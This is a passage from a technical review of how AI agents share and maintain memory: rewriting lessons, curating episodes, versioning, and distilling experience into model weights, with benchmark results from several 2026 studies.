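| What GPT-5.4 could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Edit its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, but not edit or delete | 50.0% |
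| Add and delete lessons, but not edit | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored 38.6 percent without any memory, so even the worst of these stores did no clear harm on average. But the solved puzzles contained far more useful information than the lessons drawn from them.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, banning edits in place gained about 7 points, and hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. This doesn't quite support their claim that editing in place is the most damaging single step. It suggests that much of the damage comes from early mistakes, which influence each lesson a model writes after reading them. But hiding the earlier lessons isn't a practical fix. In runs with eight puzzles per update, it brought no improvement, and because the model had no access to what it had already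 written, the store filled with repetition until it no longer fit in the context window.

Waiting for more evidence was more promising. When GPT-5.4 revised its lessons after every 32 puzzles instead of after each one, its accuracy ended at 59.0 percent rather than 43.2 percent and did not decline steadily along the way.

Records of whole episodes also did well on the other benchmarks. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 51.6 percent without memory and 91.1 percent with the records in its prompt. With lessons drawn from the same episodes, it averaged 75.3 percent under ACE, 69.0 under Agent Workflow Memory and 57.1 under Dynamic Cheatsheet, which continually rewrites one document. But on AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE's lessons, scoring 74 percent, compared with at most 70 with any selection of episodes.

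The records in these benchmark comparisons weren't strictly raw either, because a model had summarized each episode once. Those summaries were never merged or revised, so the results are stronger evidence against repeated rewriting than against summarizing.

A store also can't keep every episode forever. These tests put all of the memory into the prompt, which is possible with a hundred or so episodes but not with a hundred thousand. Zhang and colleagues accept that compression "ultimately" requires lessons of some kind. They recommend writing lessons selectively and late, and keeping the episodes as evidence that a model can return to.

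Letting the model choose when to turn episodes into lessons may not be enough. Agents that could keep raw episodes generally solved more puzzles over 400 steps than agents that had to turn everything into lessons. But in the ten-run comparison, having the choice helped GPT-5.4 only when it updated its memory after every puzzle. When it updated after batches of 8 or 32, it did slightly worse with the choice than with forced consolidation.

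### How a deleted error can return

Keeping the episodes has a drawback of its own, because some of them record what agents did while following bad advice. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish the direct reuse of a faulty entry from what they call error reproduction, in which a model reads episodes that the entry influenced and writes the error down again as a new lesson. They describe the loop as

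s_parent → eⱼ → H → s_candidate

- s_parent is a stored lesson.
- eⱼ is an episode in which an agent had that lesson in its prompt.
- H is the set of episodes that a model reads when it writes a new lesson.
- s_candidate is the new lesson.

Suppose the company's maintainer deletes "Always commit generated files". The store still holds a month of episodes in which agents committed those files, and many of those episodes ended well because the files did no harm in those projects. A model that later looks for patterns could easily conclude that committing generated files is good practice, even without having seen the deleted rule. Any lessons that other models had already derived from those episodes would also remain.

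Wang and colleagues break the risk into three probabilities. Each time a model writes a lesson, the chance that it adds a harmful one to the store after reading episodes shaped by an earlier harmful lesson is

q × α × η

where q is the chance that the model reads such episodes, α is the chance that its new lesson is then harmful, and η is the chance that the store admits it. If the values were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, for example, the result would be 6 percent. The formula doesn't predict that errors multiply. It does show where a maintainer can step in, since excluding the affected episodes brings q to zero and rejecting every harmful lesson does the same for η. Either remedy requires knowing which ones they are.

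The evidence that this loop occurs is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve both the old lesson and the new one mainly on hard tasks, which would make both look harmful even if neither was. Wang and colleagues don't report how many lessons were in each group, and they don't claim to have shown causation. A direct test would be to delete a false rule and track whether it comes back.

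### Writing lessons and throwing them away

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores episodes and their outcomes but no lessons. When a task arrives, the agent retrieves similar episodes and either reads them as they are, extracts patterns of action from the successes, draws up a broader plan from the successes, or writes warnings based on the failures. It discards any guidance it wrote once the task is over.

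To choose among these modes, the software looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each mode a score:

score = r̂ + c√(ln N / n)

Here r̂ is the mode's average reward on those tasks, with a small deduction for the extra model call needed to write guidance. N is the number of similar tasks found, n is how many of them used this mode, and c sets the size of the bonus. Modes with few trials get a larger bonus, so the software keeps testing them.

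In an example that Wang and colleagues constructed, an agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Warnings from failures have an average reward of 0.65 and a bonus of 0.54, for a total of 1.19, the highest of the four. The agent reads accounts of three failed attempts, including one in which it tried to heat a tomato that it wasn't holding. It writes a rule to pick up the object first, completes the task and deletes the rule. The successful episode stays in the store.

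Anti-Persistence averaged a 59.9 percent success rate on new tasks in tests on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, which used three open models and ten rounds of 50 training tasks each. A store of episodes alone reached 53.5 percent, lessons alone 49.0, and both together 49.3. Adding lessons to the episodes therefore made the store less useful on average. Anti-Persistence also used the fewest model calls per task on average, partly because it sometimes skipped writing guidance and the agents finished some tasks in fewer steps.

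These results are less bleak than the paper's title suggests. The same agents averaged about 41 percent without memory. Stored lessons did worse than episodes, but they beat that baseline in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

In a more direct comparison, the models wrote guidance in both conditions but stored it in only one. Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four settings. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7 percent of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7 percent when it stored it, slightly below its score without memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a more capable model on these tasks, dropped only from 96.0 to 92.7 percent. The weaker model's much larger drop fits a finding in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* that weak models need less memory.

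Having GPT-5.5 screen each new lesson before storage raised the WebShop score of a lessons-only store from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. Advice that looks sound in general may still be worse than advice written for the specific task.

An agent that discards its guidance has to work out even a reliable rule again each time. Discarding guidance also doesn't fully stop mistakes from recurring, because temporary guidance still affects what the agent does, the episode records the result, and a later model may draw the same wrong conclusion from that record.

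### From one writer to many

All of these experiments updated one store through a single process, so they did not test rewriting with many agents contributing at once. Sharing could speed up the decline. A dozen agents that each finish seven tasks a day and update the store after every task would make 400 updates within five days, while one agent would take about two months. Several agents would probably also bring more varied tasks, and Zhang and colleagues found that batches of mixed tasks produced worse lessons than batches of a single type.

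But a dozen agents gather evidence faster. If a model writes a lesson only after 32 related episodes, collecting them might take weeks with one agent but only a day or two with twelve. The same store could then hold fewer lessons, each based on more cases, if someone sorts the episodes by task before a model consolidates them.

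## The case that curation keeps a store sound

A third group of researchers thinks memory stores need the same kind of upkeep as software. Software also decays as programmers duplicate functions, let documentation fall out of date and break one component while updating another, yet many projects last for decades because people maintain them. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) uses the programmers' term "technical debt" for defects that build up in a skill library without breaking any one skill. An agent may work around such a defect during a task, but the defect stays in the library for the next agent.

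Most of the remedies come from software engineering and databases. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time and describes a common life cycle. Agents propose an entry, test it, store it, retrieve it, and later repair or remove it. A record of the changes lets a maintainer undo them. Li finds repeated evidence that testing entries before storage and repairing them afterward are important. But benchmarks often report only a final score, which reveals little about how a library changed.

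### Admission and provenance

An admission test is meant to keep out entries that are wrong from the start. An agent can test a stored program with unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the code does. Lessons in plain language are harder to test. A model can grade them, or developers can measure whether they raise an agent's score on a separate set of tasks, though measuring this takes many extra runs.

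An admission test depends on how accurately its judge evaluates entries. In a study by Xiong and colleagues, strict admission more than doubled accuracy on patient records, but the judge had the correct answers. Entries are also tested only once, when they are admitted, so the test can't catch those that go stale later.

GitHub is fairly permissive at this stage. Its Copilot agents may store any fact they discover that is likely to matter for future tasks, but only during work started by people with permission to change the repository. Some facts come from proposed changes that developers closed without accepting. Since May 2026, the permission prompt for storing an entry has shown whether the entry will apply to one user or to everyone working on the repository (GitHub, 2026).

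Provenance is easy to record. In Anthropic's store, an audit log shows which agent and session an entry came from. A maintainer can use such a log to trace a bad rule to its source and to find other entries from the same faulty session. But the log helps only if someone reads it, and few companies will have a person read the history of every entry. GitHub gives much of this work to the agents that use the entries.

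### How GitHub checks facts before using them

Copilot agents that write code, review proposed changes, and work from the command line share a store for each repository. In GitHub's example, a review agent notices the same version number in three files. It stores the fact that the numbers must match, a reason, and citations to the three lines. When a coding agent later updates one of the files, it can see the fact and update the other two.

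At the start of a session, the software puts the repository's most recent entries into the agent's prompt. Before relying on an entry, the agent checks the entry's citations against the branch it is working on, then corrects or renews the entry. The check takes a few file reads, and GitHub found no significant delay in its tests.

GitHub considered a separate curation service that would merge duplicates, resolve conflicts, track branches and remove stale facts while no agent was using them. It decided against this because of the engineering complexity and the cost of the model calls. Agents would also still have to check entries against the code when they read them, because two agents may be working on different branches and a fact that is true on one can be false on the other.

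GitHub then compared users who had the memory with users who didn't. Developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the memory and 83 percent when it didn't. Review comments received positive feedback 77 percent of the time with the memory and 75 percent without it. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.00001).

In a separate test, GitHub filled the stores by running agents on old tasks, and a larger share than usual came from abandoned branches. Even with these noisy stores, memory raised the review agent's precision (the share of its comments that were right) by 3 percent and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4 percent.

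These results are valuable because they come from stores with many writers, and the first two come from ordinary use. But they compare memory with no memory, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on checking. Measuring that would require a third group of agents that used the same facts without citations. GitHub's test with planted false facts is more direct evidence that checking works, since the agents corrected them in every case, but GitHub doesn't report how many it planted. The company was confident enough in the system to turn it on by default for individual subscribers, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

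### Linking lessons to the episodes behind them

The evidence for a lesson such as "look for the mug in the kitchen first" is the episode it came from, not a line of code. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, a system that keeps each lesson together with its episode.

After each training task, a model receives the record of the episode and is told only whether the agent succeeded. It writes a short account of why the agent succeeded or failed, plus at most three lessons. Each lesson states what to do and when, and links to both the account and the full record. The system never edits or deletes a lesson, so it avoids repeated rewriting but may keep redundant and contradictory entries.

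On a new task, the agent starts with all the lessons in its prompt. It is instructed to open the linked records when a lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed episode or conflicts with another lesson, and again whenever an action fails.

In one case from PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks, a lesson from a failed episode ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. An agent with access to records of past episodes opened a successful one, saw that the procedure worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no records followed the wrong lesson and failed.

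Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on five benchmarks, divided into eight sets of tasks. Besides PlanCraft, they used ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, AppWorld and τ³-bench Retail, in which an agent serves a simulated shop customer. On each benchmark, all methods built their memory from the same training episodes, which numbered between 38 and 54, and the memory then stayed fixed. Every method used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the scores are averages over three trials.

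| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 |
| Rules from ExpeL | 80.3 |
| Routines from Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 |
| Strategies from ReasoningBank | 81.7 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without the records | 87.0 |
| WikiTrace's lessons with the records | 90.2 |

WikiTrace had the highest score on all eight sets. The lessons added 7.5 points to the score without memory, and access to the records added another 3.2. On the three sets from PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, scored 71.2 without memory, 90.9 with lessons alone and 92.7 with both lessons and records.

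The records helped most when something had gone wrong. Agents that opened one after a blocked attempt, an unexpected obstacle or a doubt about a lesson scored 10.4 points higher than agents with lessons alone, while the advantage was 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. Agents chose when to look, so these groups of runs may differ in other ways. WikiTrace also did better in runs where the agent never opened a record. Agents in those runs reported using 19 to 28 percent fewer lessons, so the instructions may have made them more selective.

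Access to the records raised the cost per task by 17 percent. The gap remained even when Lee and colleagues ran the older systems' memory-building software over the same episodes three to nine times.

A similar link to the full episode could help at the company with a dozen coding agents, where a citation check would not catch the rule "Always commit generated files". An agent that opened the episode could see that it took place in the website project and did not justify a rule for payments, though the agent would first have to doubt the rule enough to look.

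### Why memory gets blamed for ordinary failures

An average can hide tasks that an agent solves without memory and fails with it. Lee and colleagues collected 355 such failures across all five memory methods, from tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed attempt with a successful one and assigned a cause.

| Cause | Failures |
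|---|---|
| The entry was wrong | 70 |
| The entry was valid but out of scope | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid entry | 45 |
| The agent followed one entry and missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to any entry | 171 |

In 184 of the 355 failures, the agent had followed an entry. Checking the original episode helps most with the first two causes, which account for 111 failures. Those causes produced 26 failures when agents had only WikiTrace's lessons and 13 when they also had the records.

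ExpeL, which repeatedly revises one list of rules, had the most failures due to wrong entries, with 31. Agent Workflow Memory had two, and another 11 from entries applied out of scope. It extracts routines only from successful episodes, which may explain why wrong entries caused so few failures. These counts depend on a model's reading of the agents' stated reasoning, which may not mention every entry that influenced an agent.

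Many of the 171 failures with no link to memory may be due to chance. Language models don't act identically each time, and in a long task one different choice can change the outcome. Lee and colleagues measured this with an agent that had no memory. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least two of three attempts, then ran it three more times on the solved tasks, still without memory. It failed 9.7 percent of those further attempts.

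Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 90 percent of the time. It has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least twice in three attempts, so the task will almost certainly count as solved. The agent will still fail about one in ten later attempts. Someone who added a memory store after the first three attempts could easily blame the store for those failures.

If agents with a memory system fail a tenth of the tasks they had solved before, that therefore doesn't show that the system does net harm. With WikiTrace, agents failed only 4.5 percent of such tasks, and with its lessons alone 6.5 percent. On balance, these entries made agents more reliable on tasks they could already do. The three older systems had failure rates similar to the rerun or higher. But matching the rerun doesn't prove that a store is harmless, because the store may help with some tasks and hurt performance on others.

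Some of the evidence that rewriting corrupts lessons comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.4 could solve only 10 of 19 puzzles it had once solved. Part of that loss was chance, and the gap shrank when they repeated the test. But chance can't explain the 11 puzzles that the model failed in all ten runs after a single pass of updates. It had solved each of them at least half the time without memory, and ten failures in a row at even odds would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

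### Expiry

GitHub deletes any fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days. The timer may restart when an agent successfully checks and uses the entry. Expiry limits bloat and removes stale entries that no agent has come across, without a model having to judge anything.

Expiring unused entries can also delete correct ones. Suppose entries expire after 28 days without use, agents complete 80 tasks in a repository in that time, and a stored fact applies to one task in 1,000. The chance that no agent needs the fact before it expires is 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92 percent. With 1,000 tasks in the same period, the chance falls to about 37 percent. Fixed expiry therefore suits busy stores better than quiet ones, and it tends to delete the rare discoveries that make pooling attractive.

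A store could instead set a different time limit for each kind of entry. A workaround for this week's outage may only need to last a few days, but the procedure for an annual security audit has to last more than a year.

### Merging and pruning a skill library

A library of skills needs more than deletion, because one skill may depend on the output of another. SkillOps records each skill as a contract with five parts: the conditions for using it, the operation it performs, what it produces, a test of the result, and its known ways of failing. It then connects the skills in a graph with four kinds of link:

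- A dependency link means that one skill's output meets part of another's starting conditions.
- A compatibility link means that the output also has the right format for the next skill.
- A redundancy link connects skills with the same conditions and outputs.
- An alternative link connects skills that reach the same goal in different ways.

For example, one skill might export a sales report and another might draw a chart from it. If the first produces a spreadsheet and the second accepts only plain text, the second depends on the first but is not compatible with it. SkillOps can add an adapter, a small program that converts the spreadsheet to plain text.

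The software also gives each library a health score:

H = average over all skills of [U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)], with equal weights

- U is the share of recent calls in which the skill was used successfully.
- R measures how many redundant copies the skill has.
- C is the share of its dependencies that are also compatible.
- F is how often it fails.
- G is 1 if the skill has no test for its result, and 0 if it has one.

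When the score changes enough, SkillOps merges copies, repairs skills that often fail, retires little-used duplicates, and adds missing tests and adapters. A pass over 2,000 skills takes less than a second on an ordinary processor and almost no model calls. It needs so little computation partly because it finds duplicates by comparing the operations exactly. At the company with a dozen coding agents, the forty notes advising a retry are each worded differently, so this method would probably miss them. Merging them would require a model, which could introduce new errors when rewriting them.

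Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on 185 ALFWorld tasks with the model GPT-4o-mini. An agent succeeded if its plan exactly matched the reference sequence of steps. The researchers started with 229 curated skills and added faulty variants, such as stale copies and skills with the wrong output format. The faulty share rose from 15 to 90 percent as the library grew. The researchers built these libraries themselves, so the test doesn't involve many agents adding skills over time.

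| Skills in library | SkillOps | A model ranks the skills | Keyword and similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 79.5% | 51.0% | 43.4% |
| 500 | 78.9% | 49.7% | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 79.5% | 49.7% | 34.6% |
| 2,000 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 35.9% |

The stability of SkillOps is more impressive than its lead. In this comparison, the other methods lacked the correct details for each step, such as which object to move. When the model-ranking method had those details, it scored 70.6 percent with 200 skills, so most of the 28-point gap at that size did not come from maintenance. That method also lost less than two points as the library filled with faulty skills, while plain search lost more than seven.

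SkillOps includes its own planner, which selects compatible skills and repairs failures during a task. Removing the planner cut success from 79.5 to 15.7 percent, whereas removing library maintenance cut it to 71.9. When Song and colleagues gave maintained libraries to seven other agents without changing the agents, success rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points, with the largest gain in an agent that relied on search. Maintenance helped, but the 200-skill library used for this test had little damage to repair.

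### Cleaning up between sessions

GitHub decided against offline curation, but other companies offer it. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that agents add to a store piecemeal, so duplicates, contradictions and stale entries build up over many sessions. In what the company calls dreaming, a model reads the store and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new, reorganized store. The original stays intact, so a developer can compare the two and reject the new one.

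Dreaming can also find patterns that no single agent would notice, such as a mistake that several agents keep making. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the legal AI company Harvey tested dreaming and its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold. The agents must therefore have completed at most about 17 percent of those tasks before. Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or say whether the comparison was with ordinary memory or with none, so the figure is weak evidence of what dreaming itself adds.

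Letta, which makes agents with long-term memory, has a similar process called defragmentation. The software backs up the memory, then an agent splits large files, merges duplicates and arranges the result in 15 to 25 files. Letta gives no measurements of its effect.

OpenAI has applied the idea to documentation. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes how OpenAI's agents wrote every line of a software product, including its documentation. A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, reports that the team periodically runs "garbage collection" agents to look for inconsistencies in the documentation.

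In all these processes, a model rewrites what earlier models wrote, the step that Zhang and colleagues found harmful. Dreaming has some protection because the model can return to the transcripts instead of working only from old lessons. But the model also reads the old lessons, and in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, hiding them raised accuracy by 20 points. A fair test of dreaming would repeat it many times on the same tasks and compare the resulting store with both the original store and no store, but none of the three companies reports such a test.

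### Versioning and rollback

Versioning limits the damage from any of these repairs. In Anthropic's store, every change creates a new version of the entry, and deleting the entry doesn't delete its earlier versions. To undo a change, a developer retrieves an earlier version and writes its text back. Anthropic always keeps the most recent versions but may delete older ones after 30 days, so a team that notices a bad consolidation months later may need its own backup.

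Undoing one entry may not be enough, because other entries may repeat its mistake. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves the whole memory each time an agent writes to it. A user can then restore an earlier version by giving its number or describing the change to undo.

They tested this by having the software store each long conversation in full, then answer questions as if the later part had never happened. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, rollback, which removed the later information from memory, scored 36.1 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. Searching the unrestored memory scored 28.9, and giving the model the full history with an instruction to ignore the later part scored 19.3.

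Choosing the right version was harder. When ChronoMem worked from a description in words, its first choice was correct only 20.5 percent of the time on these conversations. Restoring a version also deletes every later one. That may be acceptable for one user's memory, but in a shared store it would discard other agents' good work. If a dozen agents each add five entries a day, going back ten days to remove one bad rule would erase 600 entries. Su and colleagues didn't test a store with many simultaneous writers.

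Git, the version-control program that most programmers use, offers finer control. *GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) stored an agent's lessons and reasoning in git and compared this with three other kinds of store. Writing an entry to git took about 15 milliseconds, and searching the history took about 48. A maintainer could inspect each change, compare versions and replay earlier reasoning.

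On 500 mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 66.6 percent without memory and 65.8 percent with the git store. Versioning did not clearly lower accuracy, but no store reliably improved it either. An early test on 40 science questions showed a 15-point gain for git, which shrank to one point when Shekar and colleagues repeated the test with 98 questions.

Their store helped only when it held a near-copy of the problem. A worked example that used the right method with different numbers did not help even a 32-billion-parameter model. WikiTrace produced much larger gains on new tasks, probably because its tasks shared rules that an agent could learn from earlier episodes, such as which commands a program accepted. So even a perfectly maintained store can be useless if its lessons don't apply to the current task.

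### When evidence is expensive to recheck

The main objection to this view is that its best deployed example comes from programming, where checking is unusually easy. GitHub's design relies on useful facts about code being hard to find but easy to verify. An agent can quickly open a file to check a claim about code, but it can't so easily verify that customers in one industry prefer short proposals, or that a supplier gives discounts at the end of the quarter.

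This limit applies to GitHub's own product, Copilot, which stores users' personal preferences as well as facts about code. Copilot can support a preference with quotations from the user, but it can't check the code to find out whether the user still wants the same thing, so it "uses its best judgment".

Defenders of curation can reply that an agent doesn't always need to recheck the world. WikiTrace's agents consulted records of past episodes, and a company can keep similar records of sales calls or negotiations. A record can show that a general rule about customers came from two conversations, or that a discount followed an unusually large order. Such records help with lessons that were wrong or too broad from the start.

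Checking lessons against records helps less when the lessons were right at the time but may now be out of date. The record of last year's negotiation can confirm that a supplier gave a discount, but not that the supplier still does. To find out, the agent would have to ask or wait for the next negotiation. Even a record of the right conversation may leave out why the other person agreed.

WikiTrace's results fit this concern only weakly. Its smallest gain over no memory was in the simulated shop, where the score rose from 86.8 to 88.2, well within the variation between trials. The agent was already doing well there without memory, so it had less room to improve.

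Some maintenance works without rechecking the evidence. A store can retire entries that repeatedly lead to failure, if someone records the outcomes, and it can delete entries after a fixed time. It could also delete entries sooner if agents can't verify them. GitHub currently applies the same 28-day limit to code facts and personal preferences.

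## The case for moving experience into model weights

However well a company maintains its text store, each agent still starts a task by searching for notes that other agents left. A fourth group of researchers regards this as a stopgap. They think copies of a model will learn lastingly from each other only when developers train the model on what the copies have encountered. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares current models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories and rely on diaries and whiteboards. The comparison understates the models' limitation, because such patients can still improve at motor skills with practice.

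The essay argues that text in a prompt probably recombines abilities a model already has, while training can build new ones. Patel makes a similar argument using the example of saxophone students. The essay also gives the opposing case that models may not need to learn as people do, just as airplanes fly without flapping their wings. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects that developers who keep scaling existing systems will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

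One advantage of putting shared experience into weights is that all copies can use the same update. Providers keep costs down by serving many users at once from the same weights, so separate weights for each user would be expensive.

### How context distillation works

The usual way to move text into weights is context distillation, which trains a model to act as if it had read something that is no longer in its prompt. It uses two copies of one model:

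1. The teacher receives a task together with the stored experience.
2. The student receives the same task without the experience.
3. One of them writes an answer. At each step, both assign a probability to every token that could come next.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move toward the teacher's.

After many such tasks, the student should behave as the teacher did, with no store to search. In older versions the teacher writes the answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, have the student write them, which makes the training "on-policy", meaning that a model learns from its own outputs. Their loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

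L(θ) = average over y of [log π_θ(y | x) − log π(y | x, c)]

- x is the task and c is the experience, in their case an expert's demonstration.
- y is an answer that the student writes.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to that answer.
- π(y | x, c) is the probability that the teacher gives to it with the experience in view.

Suppose the payments project has switched to a new test command. The student gives the new command a probability of 20 percent and the old one 80 percent. The teacher, which has the updated entry in its prompt, gives them 90 and 10 percent. The loss is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results from a variant that swaps the student's and teacher's probabilities in this formula.

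Researchers tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model could learn from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Some questions asked directly for facts from the articles. Others, such as which countries required humanitarian aid in 2025, depended on those facts without mentioning them.

| How the model got the facts | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
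|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy context distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The last row represents perfect retrieval, which real stores don't have. In *Memento-Skills*, the top-ranked skill was appropriate only 58 percent of the time, so a distilled model might well outperform a store that agents have to search.

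Distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it depended on a capable teacher. On a set of science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. Some student models also picked up the teacher's habit of beginning answers with "Based on the text...", even when they had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left noisy ones to future work, but the lessons in a shared store are often noisy.

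### What becomes harder to trace and correct

Once experience is in the weights, an agent doesn't have to retrieve it, and forty near-duplicate notes can't push it out of the prompt. But nobody can read it there. At the company with a dozen coding agents, a maintainer can trace, narrow or delete the rule "Always commit generated files" while it is in a text store. If training has moved the rule into the weights, the maintainer can see only that the agents keep committing generated files.

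*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* explains that training spreads an experience across many weights, which makes it hard to determine what else the change affects. It also becomes much harder to set an expiry date, record provenance or delete a single item. In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) similarly rate interference between items as low for text and high for weights, and deleting one item as easy for text and difficult for weights. Text also transfers easily to a different model, which matters to a company that changes models every few months.

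Searching a memory store takes more compute as the number of entries grows, while running a model takes the same amount however much it has learned. Related experiences can also combine in the weights into knowledge more general than any one of them. This is possible because the experiences share the same weights, which also lets them interfere with each other.

A weight update can also change behavior unrelated to the lesson. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives the example of a model that reliably refuses a harmful request until later learning changes how it classifies the request. A developer would have to repeat the safety tests after each update. A bad text entry can cause harm too, but the developer can remove it and return to the model that passed the tests.

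### Cortex

*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Zhejiang University, is the most detailed recent attempt to write experience into weights with few side effects. The method starts with a text, such as a new fact, the documentation for a software package or a summary of an agent's experience. The model writes questions that the text might help answer, then answers them with the text in view. These answers become the training material. For agents, the tasks come from the training environment, and only successful episodes are used.

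Only the teacher then receives the text, as in other context distillation. Cortex trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities and its internal state at each layer. It changes only the model's feed-forward layers, which earlier research linked to storing facts. One version, called Synaptic, makes small adjustments to the existing weights in these layers. The other, Structural, leaves those weights unchanged and adds a few new units. All earlier weights stay frozen while an update trains.

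The researchers measured two things:

consolidation = (score after training − score before) / (score with the text in the prompt − score before)

retention = score after training / score before, on questions the text should not affect

In the main test, a 14-billion-parameter model learned 50 facts one after another. Structural ended with 88.9 percent consolidation and 99.8 percent retention, while the best older fact-editing method reached 28.5 percent consolidation. Four of the older methods also damaged the model so badly that more than 86 percent of its answers about the facts got stuck repeating themselves or ran to the length limit. With Structural, none of the model's answers did.

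The model correctly answered 95 percent of direct questions about new facts, but only 49 percent of questions that required a further inference from them.

To keep earlier facts, Cortex also had to practice old questions whenever it learned a new fact. This practice kept accuracy above 96 percent. Without it, accuracy on a fact fell after 25 later updates to 40.5 percent with Structural and 8.0 percent with Synaptic. Freezing the weights that hold a fact therefore doesn't protect it, because later updates change the computation around those weights.

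Results with agents' own experience varied. On ALFWorld's household chores, one model gained about 30 percent more from training than from reading the summary, though retention was only about 88 percent. On customer-service tasks, a different model succeeded 60.3 percent of the time without the summary and 64.7 percent with it. After training, it scored 62.0 percent with Structural and 56.3 percent with Synaptic, so Synaptic made it worse at these tasks than it was before training.

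Cortex's results also suggest how hard it is to withdraw a belief. In one set of tests, three models learned to refuse questions about particular subjects. They mostly succeeded, to varying degrees, but their scores on neighboring subjects fell by about 9 to 20 points out of 100. Zhang, He and colleagues point out that even when a model stops giving an answer, it may still contain the knowledge behind it.

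The 50 facts came from a single list, and the researchers had chosen them to be compatible with each other. Many agents would also supply conflicting rules, and Cortex has no special way to resolve the conflicts. Size could be another problem, because each update added 0.74 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 entries learned one by one would add 7.4 billion, over half the size of the original model. Learning entries in batches would save space but can weaken consolidation, which fell from over 90 percent to between 45 and 59 percent when one model learned the documentation for 15 software packages together.

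### A robot arm that learned only the average correction

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) compared storing the same experience in model weights and in a text store. Tu pre-registered the study, recording the hypotheses and main tests before training any model. The task was to move a simulated robot arm to within 5 centimeters of a cube.

The teacher, a 31-billion-parameter model that could process images, wrote a lesson after every attempt. Before a new attempt, it retrieved lessons from similar situations, each with the camera image from the start of its episode. Tu trained four students on the teacher's records. All four learned its actions, and some also learned to write out its reasoning, the gist of the lessons it had retrieved, or both. Each student made 100 attempts without the store of lessons and 100 with a frozen copy of it.

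| What the student learned from | Successes without the store | Successes with the store |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 25 | 53 |
| Actions and lessons | 19 | 55 |
| Actions and reasoning | 15 | 49 |
| Actions, reasoning and lessons | 26 | 53 |
| No extra training | 22 (separate run) | 48 |

In the first registered comparison, the student that learned everything succeeded 26 times and the one that learned only actions succeeded 25 times, so training on the lessons brought no detectable benefit. In the second, a student with the store succeeded 49 times, compared with 26 for the fully trained student without it. The same weights that succeeded 49 times with the store succeeded 15 times without it. When students had the store, training made no clear difference.

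The arm's first movement suggests why. Without memory, the teacher's first move had a large average bias, which retrieved lessons reduced. All four students learned roughly this smaller bias, even the two whose training material left out the lessons, but they applied much the same correction at every starting position. With the store, the first move varied more and correlated with the correction each position needed (0.29 to 0.49). No student's first move did so without the store.

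If a robot arm overshoots nearby cubes by 2 centimeters and distant ones by 10, pulling back by the average of 6 centimeters every time still misses every cube by 4 centimeters. Tu concludes that corrections that hold across situations can go into the weights, while those that depend on the situation belong in the prompt.

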